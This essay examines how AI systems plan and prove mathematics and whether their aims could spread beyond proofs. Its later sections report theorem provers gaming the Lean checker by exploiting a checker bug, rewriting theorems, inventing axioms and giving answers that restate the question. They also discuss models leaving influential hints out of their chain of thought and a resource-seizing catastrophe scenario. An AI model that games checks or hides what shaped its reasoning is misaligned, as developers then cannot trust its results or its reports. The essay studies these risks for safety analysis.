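In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) measured how often a model's chain of thought leaves out something that influenced its answer. They added hints about the answer to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its chain of thought only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time. Maier's participants mentioned the swinging cord that had helped them about as often. These models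 are from early 2025, and a multiple-choice question requires less written reasoning than a research problem, where a model may depend on its text to keep track of intermediate results. But readers of a proof would also find it hard to notice that the model had left out something that influenced it.

A language model can look ahead in computation that it doesn't write out. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined the internal workings of another Claude model as it continued a rhyme whose first line ended in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, it had activated its internal representation of "rabbit", the word that would end the line. When the researchers suppressed that representation, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit", which showed that it had been choosing the earlier words to suit an ending it hadn't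 yet written.

This is a case of planning in a system that only outputs the next word. The plan covers a single line of verse, which is about as far ahead as the poet sees in Ngo's example of how little planning good work might need. So a model may be planning even when its transcript contains no written plan, but there is no direct evidence that models silently plan whole proofs, such as by choosing a lemma for a theorem it will serve twenty pages later.

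### Questions from a list

Daniel Litt, who was among the first to check the unit distance proof, points out that human mathematicians choose a few questions out of curiosity and try to understand them deeply, while the best autonomous AI mathematics has come from working through whole lists of problems and solving some of them. Liu gives figures for the scale of this work. Aletheia, a Google DeepMind research agent, solved four open problems by itself in a study of 700 Erdős problems. In October 2026, OpenAI released 372 families of results after its model had attempted about 4,000 problems.

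When an AI system works through a list of problems, the process is closer to trial and error than to planning. The system doesn't have to predict which problem it can solve, because it can fail on most of them and still solve some. Within each problem, it has a precise goal that somebody else wrote down. These successes are therefore much better evidence of how a solver reaches a given theorem than of how anyone arrives at a question, which is the part of research that Thurston and Atiyah cared about most. Wood also warns that the unit distance result doesn't show how often AI systems have claimed a proof and been wrong. A survey of prizewinners has a similar gap, because it doesn't show how many sudden ideas came to nothing.

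A system that works only on its assigned question can miss other consequences of its result. Liu describes an agent, Rethlas, that refuted a conjecture about certain polynomials in about five hours. The people who wrote up the result generalized the agent's construction and used it to refute a second conjecture about the same polynomials. Rethlas hadn't gone beyond the first conjecture, though nobody had asked it to. Hadamard similarly complained of his own habit of aiming too narrowly.

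### Working forward, backward and against the proof

A long proof needs many intermediate results, and something has to choose them. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Like a Mathematician*, describe a workflow that makes these choices openly. It divides the work among separate language-model sessions that run at the same time:

- forward workers prove new results from established ones;
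- backward scouts look for statements that would be enough to prove the theorem;
- adversarial scouts look for counterexamples to proposed intermediate claims.

Another session checks every proof, and a coordinator reads the reports and decides what to try next. The design deliberately imitates mathematicians, and Huang and colleagues cite Pólya for it.

Joseph Yukich posed one of their problems in 1989. It starts with n random points in a square, each holding an equal share of a fixed amount of sand. The sand is then spread evenly over the square so that it moves the shortest possible distance on average. That distance shrinks roughly like √(log n / n). Yukich asked whether the distance divided by √(log n / n) approaches a fixed number as n grows.

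The workflow first tried cutting the square into quarters, which relates the cost for 4n points to the cost for n. The counterexample search showed that this wasn't enough, because a quantity can change less and less between n and 4n without ever settling. For example, sin(log log n) does this while swinging between −1 and 1 forever.

The next idea was to join the opposite edges of the square, since mathematicians already knew the constant for the resulting surface. The minimum cost equals the best score that any "height map" of the square can achieve, where a height map's slope cannot exceed 1. On the joined surface, the heights must also agree where the edges meet. Forward workers tried to arrange this by subtracting one common correction from all the maps with the same edge heights, but got stuck.

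An adversarial scout then found out why. Suppose the right edge is 0.2 higher than the left. Any correction that removes the difference must rise with a slope of at least 0.2 somewhere. A permitted map can have slope −1 at that spot, and subtracting the correction would make its slope −1.2 or steeper, which is not allowed. A different correction would only change where this happens.

Meanwhile a backward scout had asked what the theorem needed and found that it depended only on the average best score of the whole family of maps, not on the individual maps. The coordinator dropped the correction and assigned the task of finding another family with the same average. The solution was to group similar maps and use half the difference between any two in a group. Suppose the scores in a group range from −3 to 7. The best half-difference scores (7 − (−3))/2 = 5. If the random variation had the opposite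 sign, which is equally likely, the scores would range from −7 to 3. The two best scores, 7 and 3, also average 5, so the change preserves the average exactly. Subtracting also cancels what the two maps have in common, leaving a difference small enough to flatten near the edges.

The rest of the proof came from an early line of work that the workflow had stopped pursuing. It showed how to get from the average cost to the cost for a single growing set of points. Lean confirmed the final theorem, so the answer to Yukich's question is yes.

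The coordinator plans explicitly, keeping the theorem as its goal and replacing an intermediate aim when it learns that the aim is impossible or unnecessary. It doesn't know all the steps in advance, and it learned what the proof needed partly through failed attempts. Huang and colleagues also report that their most persistent difficulty was a series of correct proofs that led away from the problem. This supports one of Yudkowsky and Soares's claims, that a solver able to prove things also needs some way to keep its steps directed at the theorem.

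It is harder to say whether this organization made the difference. Huang and colleagues also ran Danus, an earlier agent system without the three separate roles, on two other problems. These were Jean-François Le Gall's 2014 conjecture about random networks of triangles and Harold Grad's 1970 conjecture that the volumes a plasma can occupy inside a fixed ring-shaped vessel have a positive total length on the number line. Danus proved only theorems that relied on unproved assumptions. The new workflow proved Le Gall's conjecture, and Grad's for vessels close to a symmetrical ring. For Grad's problem, Danus had looked for an unbroken range of volumes, while a backward scout noticed that the conjecture allows gaps in that range.

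But the Danus runs had different operating conditions, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge, and each problem was run only once. A different model, computing budget or stopping point could explain some or all of the gap. They say that a proper test would start each version from the same unfinished proof and keep the model, budget and stopping point the same. Danus also has a main agent that plans routes and assigns work, so the runs compare two ways of planning and provide little evidence about what would happen without planning.

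In two recorded runs, AI systems used only a small share of the facts they proved. In a Danus run that Liu describes, the agents proved 3,157 facts and needed 499 of them, or 16%, for the main theorem. Its successor, Pharos, proved 273 larger facts in another run and used four. A planner with perfect foresight would have proved only those four. Some of the other 269 may have helped by ruling out routes, but the agents clearly couldn't tell in advance which facts they would need.

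### Claude and the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is that all the important zeros of the zeta function lie on one line. In August 2026, three months before the full proof, Claude found that at least half of them do, and soon raised this to two thirds. The previous record was 5/12. *More Than Two Thirds of the Zeta Zeros on the Critical Line* (2026), which lists Claude as its author, includes an account of the discovery.

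A user, Jarred Sumner, had asked Claude to prove the whole hypothesis. Claude started 23 copies of itself on different lines of attack. Each had to test its ideas on similar functions for which the hypothesis is false, and to name the first step it couldn't justify. Most reported reasons why their approach couldn't work. One copy, called E2, was assigned to bound the number of negative eigenvalues of a certain matrix, which would limit the number of zeros off the line. E2 found that this approach gave nothing, so it counted the positive eigenvalues instead.

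In the counting argument, each zero on the line contributes one positive eigenvalue. Zeros off the line come in pairs, and each pair also contributes only one. Suppose there are 100 zeros, and a calculation with prime numbers shows that there are at least 75 positive eigenvalues. The number of positive eigenvalues is 100 minus the number of pairs, so there can be at most 25 pairs, which leaves at least 50 zeros on the line.

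The paper calls this "the accident" and advises readers to "expect the result to arrive sideways". This account resembles Poincaré's story of the omnibus, and the record made at the time corrects it in much the same way. Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* reproduces E2's messages, with notes explaining that E2's instructions named the goal but didn't suggest the route. One ingredient also appeared well before the idea itself, when E2 wrote a script at 22:31 with an unexplained extra column for the share of eigenvalues that must be positive. At 23:48, after about 37 minutes of near-silence, it wrote out the whole argument at once. The record doesn't include the model's private reasoning, so we can't see how it reached the argument in that time, just as we can't see what happened in Poincaré's head.

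The full proof came from a closer partnership. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes a note in which Alpöge says he set the direction. He saw that two quite different ideas worked together in a simplified setting and guided Claude to the corresponding situation in the real problem. From there, he writes, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

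He gives one of what he says were tens of examples. An older argument by Sergei Stepanov proves a version of the hypothesis for other number systems, using functions that equal zero many times over at the same point. Such repeated zeros help with counting because a polynomial of degree 100, for example, can have a tenfold zero at no more than ten points. Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to a repeated zero, so Alpöge and Claude imitated one with a chain of "theta lifts", operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Claude suggested that for a sum over numbers up to X, the chain should have √X lifts, or 1,000 when X is 1,000,000. Alpöge found this astonishing, and then asked what else it could have been.

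In this account, the human contribution was to choose which analogy to pursue, the kind of choice that Gowers's rules explain least well. A person doesn't always have to make that choice, since the unit distance proof was found without such help. Alpöge, who works for Anthropic, wrote his note within days, so it is good evidence of who suggested what. He doesn't explain how Claude arrived at √X. Claude could have worked out what different lengths would lead to or recognized a familiar pattern.

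No one will learn this from the proof soon. It consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, and McBurnett notes in *After the heroes* (2026) that no human has read them all. A team at Anthropic working with Claude has since cut it to about 300,000 lines, and others have begun the slow digestion that Tao describes. Alpöge thinks the proof's difficulty is a sign that mathematicians still lack the right concepts, and Grothendieck would have said much the same. Youness Lamzouri, who rederived Claude's summer result by a more intuitive method, compared the two approaches to archaeology. He told Live Science in *This is what happened with Claude and me* (2026) that big machines can dig out a treasure, but people dig carefully because they want to know how it came to be there.

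### Euclid's propositions proved again

If AI systems and people think about mathematics differently, their proofs might differ too. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, had three language models prove all 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements*, using only definitions, axioms and earlier propositions. They then compared what each proof cites with the citations in Thomas Heath's standard English edition. For two sets of citations A and B, the similarity is

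|A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

or the number of items in both sets divided by the number in either. If one proof cites three results and another cites four, with two in common, the similarity is 2/5, or 0.4.

Three runs of Claude Opus 4.6 had an average similarity of 0.68 to one another, but only 0.37 to Euclid. About 40% of the citations in these runs were to definitions and axioms, compared with 13% in Euclid, who relied more on propositions he had already proved. Telling another model, GPT-6 Astra, to prefer established propositions made almost no difference. This fits Aryal's finding that AI-written Lean proofs reuse intermediate results less than the main human library does. Gowers thinks people work the opposite way, replacing a word with its definition almost as a last resort.

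The difference is smaller than the averages suggest. Li and colleagues judged that only about 27% of the Opus proofs took a really different path. Most of the rest followed Euclid's reasoning but differed in how much detail they cited, for example by naming an axiom that Heath leaves unstated. The 0.68 also compares one model with itself, and the only human proofs are Euclid's, so we can't tell whether two people working separately would resemble each other any more than Claude resembles Euclid.

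Even a large difference in citations between two finished proofs may not reflect a difference in how they were found. A person might find a proof by using a powerful theorem and then rewrite it from the definitions for beginners. Identical proofs can also be found in different ways. AlphaProof and a prose model could both write the same induction proof of the formula for the odd numbers, line for line. AlphaProof might have compared dozens of branches first, while the prose model wrote down an argument that appeared many times in its training data.

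## Whether aims inside mathematics become aims about the world

A solver can plan a whole proof, with lemmas and examples as steps, without planning anything outside mathematics. The argument for expecting dangerous AI concerns plans about the world, in which a step might be to acquire a computer and an outcome might be that nobody can switch the planner off. Even if research requires planning, we would need a further argument to conclude that a solver also makes plans about the world.

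### Two planners with the same goal

The five parts of the planning model show where the difference lies.

| Part | Planner confined to inference | Planner that can also act in the world |
|---|---|---|
| States | What it has proved so far | What it has proved, how many computers it has, how much time is left and who is helping |
| Steps | Valid inferences | Inferences, renting computers, asking for help or more time |
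| Prediction | What follows from what | Also how people and machines will respond |
| Goal | A proof of the theorem | A proof of the theorem |
| Rule | Take the step most likely to lead to the goal | Take the step most likely to lead to the goal |

Suppose exactly one of 1,000,000 candidate arguments is a proof, a computer can check 100 candidates a day, and the deadline is 100 days away. The confined planner can check 10,000 candidates, so it has a 1% chance of success. The other planner can spend the first ten days acquiring 99 more computers, then check 10,000 candidates a day for 90 days, which gives it a 90% chance. If it can also talk someone into extending the deadline by ten days, it is certain to succeed.

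Getting computers isn't an end in itself for either planner. One gets more only because its model of the situation includes them and the problem is too big for the computer it has. If there were only 5,000 candidates to check, that computer would finish in 50 days, and 99 more wouldn't make success more likely.

Acquiring resources and staying in operation help with a very wide range of goals, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls instrumental convergence. LessWrong's *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* describes an extreme case, possibly first suggested by Minsky, in which someone asks an AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis and it turns all the matter in the solar system into computing material, killing everyone. This would require an AI that could act in the world and had no limit on the resources it could use for the proof.

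AlphaProof is close to the confined planner, since its steps are Lean commands. Claude had more options when it worked on the Riemann hypothesis in August 2026, because it could start copies of itself. It did this to carry out a user's request, but starting copies is a way to use more computing power, not an inference, so AI systems doing research already take some steps outside mathematics.

### The case that the gap is small

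Yudkowsky's comparison with red and blue cars suggests that a system able to choose good steps in a proof is close to being able to do so elsewhere. *Misalignment and Catastrophe* (2024) gives a further reason to expect this from AI that does large-scale science. Such work involves many new and varied obstacles, so an AI that can overcome them will behave roughly as though it picks actions to achieve an outcome. A long mathematical project has such obstacles too. A program may run out of memory, or the only expert on a method may not have written it down. A system that could handle only logical obstacles would get stuck, so its developers have a reason to train it to handle the others.

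But the examples in *Misalignment and Catastrophe*, such as the Manhattan Project and curing cancer, are much broader than proving a theorem. Yudkowsky himself treated mathematics as less dangerous than science when he debated Ngo in 2021. He said that a scientist has to form hypotheses about the real world, and that designing an experiment means searching for a set-up that will have particular effects. He thought an AI trained to prove theorems would plausibly be slower than others to become capable of taking over the world.

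The proof of the Riemann hypothesis nonetheless alarmed him. In a reaction quoted by Mowshowitz, he called it "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". He wrote that people had named this problem in advance as a warning sign more often than any other, so nobody could still suggest that AI was solving just the famous problems that happened to be easy for it. A week earlier, forecasters had expected a proof in 2035, though Mowshowitz thinks their real expectation was somewhat earlier because many of them don't keep their forecasts up to date.

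Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the proof to make AI very good at anything people can test conclusively, including making better AI. He compared the news to a private company announcing that it had produced a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%. The same process might soon produce weapons-grade uranium, though 15% is below that level.

Yudkowsky's argument is about methods, and he doesn't claim that Claude wanted anything more than a proof. His fear could come true even if a prover's aims never spread beyond mathematics, because developers could use the same methods to train AI for work in the world. The exception he made in 2021, for a shallow system that knew only mathematics, doesn't cover this proof, because Claude is a general-purpose model. But Anthropic trained Claude for many kinds of work, so its other abilities needn't have come from learning mathematics.

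### Proofs that only pass the check

Training could also give a prover an aim that isn't mathematical. Developers often reward a prover when Lean accepts its work, so a prover that gets Lean to accept its work without proving the theorem earns the same reward.

Lean checks whether a proof establishes a statement as written in Lean, but it can't check whether that statement is the one the person meant. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) examined about 10,000 problems from five collections used to test provers, including different versions of the same collection. Their programs flagged 4,833 possible faults and confirmed 398 of them, some by finding a counterexample and others by showing that a problem's assumptions contradict one another. Anything follows from contradictory assumptions, so a prover can get credit for such a problem without doing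 the intended mathematics. Other faults make a problem impossible to solve, which lowers a prover's score.

Some problems ask for an answer as well as a proof. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) points out that a prover can supply an answer that only repeats the question. For example, a prover asked for the sum of the first n odd numbers could answer "the sum of the first n odd numbers." Lean accepts this because it is true, and provers trained on such problems learn to exploit the shortcut. The prover hasn't broken any rule of mathematics, but the developers wanted a solution and rewarded any answer that could be proved correct.

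If Lean itself has a flaw, it may accept a proof that doesn't establish anything, and the reward is then completely separate from mathematics. According to *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026), the developers of DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a Chinese system, reported that one version of it had exploited such a flaw. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found that at least three of the system's claimed proofs depended on the flaw, which current versions of Lean don't have.

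The Chinese company Meituan had a similar problem while training its prover. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) describes fake proofs that changed the theorem or relied on axioms the model had made up. Replacing a theorem with another wouldn't help someone who wanted to prove the original, so these tricks make sense only as ways of passing the check. Meituan added a program that compares each proof with the original statement.

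A prover can learn to cheat without representing the reward and working toward it. Suppose that on very hard problems, one attempt in 1,000 uses a loophole that always passes, while only one honest attempt in 10,000 succeeds. A million attempts then produce 1,000 passes through the loophole and about 100 honest ones. Training makes rewarded behaviour more likely, and about 91% of the rewarded attempts here are cheating, so the prover will cheat more and more, even if it has no representation of a checker. On easier problems, where half the honest attempts succeed, the loophole accounts for only about 0.2% of the passes.

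If a prover looked for another trick as soon as its developers blocked the one it was using, that would be better evidence that it was pursuing acceptance. Meituan's prover used several tricks, but training could have reinforced each separately. Ammanamanchi and colleagues warn that provers trained by reinforcement learning "will find and exploit any verification loophole that increases reward". A handful of cases can't establish such a general claim, but the calculation above gives a reason to expect this exploitation on hard problems.

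These cases also show that a planner is confined to inference only to the extent that its checker is reliable, because a bug in the checker can let the planner take a step that isn't an inference. But the provers cheated only in the answers and proofs they submitted, and none of the cheating involved acquiring computers or influencing people.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis probably doesn't rely on a loophole. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that independent mathematicians verified it with several different proof-checkers, so a bug in one of them would not have been enough to let a false proof pass. People can check that it proves the right statement by reading only the statement and the definitions it uses, not all 17 million lines.

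### Why a goal might stay small

Power is useful only for goals large enough to benefit from it. Ngo made this point in 2020, the year before his debate with Yudkowsky, in *AGI safety from first principles*. He lists six traits that make a system more goal-directed, all of them matters of degree:

- self-awareness, or understanding that it is part of the world and affects it;
- planning, or considering many possible sequences of actions, including long ones;
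- consequentialism, or choosing among plans by the value of their outcomes;
- scale, or taking account of effects that are far away or far in the future;
- coherence, or being united behind the plan it judges best;
- flexibility, or changing its plans as circumstances change.

AlphaProof shows a good deal of planning and consequentialism, and it can easily switch to a different line of argument. But its states include nothing outside the proof, so it has no self-awareness, its goals are very small in scale, and power would not help it reach them.

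Ngo thinks training has to select for the six traits, and he doesn't expect them to appear just because a system is intelligent. An AI that answers questions, for example, might consider only plans for working through one subproblem after another. He also notes that the skills people find hardest are often the easiest for AI, so it may be easier to build an AI that does scientific research than one with humanlike goals and desires.

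He also gives reasons why small goals might grow. Humans evolved in a fairly limited environment, yet some now try to influence the whole world, or events centuries from now. An AI that always earned rewards by accumulating resources might come to want as many resources as possible. Developers will also try to make AI pursue longer-term goals, because some valuable jobs, such as running a company, require them. By the same reasoning, an AI mathematician rewarded in training for managing larger and larger projects would be more likely to develop large goals than one that had only finished proofs.

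Joe Carlsmith argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that developers don't need to give AI long-term consequentialist motivations that would be safe however hard it pursued them. This makes him less worried than Yudkowsky and Soares, especially about AI of intermediate ability. In mathematics, a bounded task might be to work on a theorem for at most 100 days, on one computer, and then report either a proof or the progress so far. If the planner with access to 99 more computers had this goal, it would not use them, because that would count as failure.

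If a planner's only goal is to find the proof, and the limit on computers is a separate rule, the planner has a reason to get around that rule. As a related precaution, Yudkowsky suggested in 2021 restricting how much an AI can attend to at once and raising that limit only as far as the problem requires. He didn't think such precautions would be enough, even in combination.

Published accounts of the unit distance disproof and the Riemann proof don't report that the AI systems sought anything beyond their tasks. Snider (2026), in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, agrees with Yudkowsky that AI will soon make similar leaps in AI research, but he is reassured that superhuman research arrived before AI could act independently across a broad range of real-world tasks. He calls this "a lucky ordering for safety". He admits that the order was a coincidence, because AI companies are also training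 their models to act independently. If they succeed, the same models will have both abilities, so the order is poor evidence that the gap will last.

The lack of reports is also weaker evidence than it seems. The published records of the AI systems' work are incomplete. The systems also reached their results with the computing power they had, so, like the planner with only 5,000 candidates to check, they had no reason to acquire more. It would be more informative to watch what a system that can act in the world does when it can't prove a theorem with the resources it has.

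### What human mathematicians show

Studying mathematicians can't show that mathematical ability can exist without wider aims, because they all have plans for the rest of their lives too. They also act outside mathematics to get theorems proved. Erdős offered money for solutions, Gowers recruited collaborators through his blog, and Wiles brought in Taylor to help.

They also don't show that mathematical ability requires wider aims. People had drives and made plans long before anyone proved a theorem, so mathematicians would have both wider aims and mathematical ability even if neither depended on the other. Ngo compares a capable AI without goals to the human visual system, which is very useful without being very goal-directed itself. When he brought up the visual cortex in 2021, Yudkowsky replied that no animal is only a visual cortex. That is true, but engineers have built programs that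 recognize images and do little else. It is harder to say whether anyone can isolate the ability to do research in the same way, because research involves choosing what to do next.

Mathematicians show that someone can pursue a goal intensely without the pursuit spreading to everything else. Wiles worked on Fermat's Last Theorem for eight years without trying to take control of anyone else's work, and he was content to stop once he had the proof.

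Part of the explanation may be that more resources wouldn't have helped Wiles much. A hundred assistants might not have found the missing idea any sooner than he did in September 1994. But he also had a conscience and other things he cared about, and other people could have stopped him if he had gone too far. An AI system might lack those restraints. It could also gain much more from extra resources than Wiles could, since it can run more copies of itself on extra computers.
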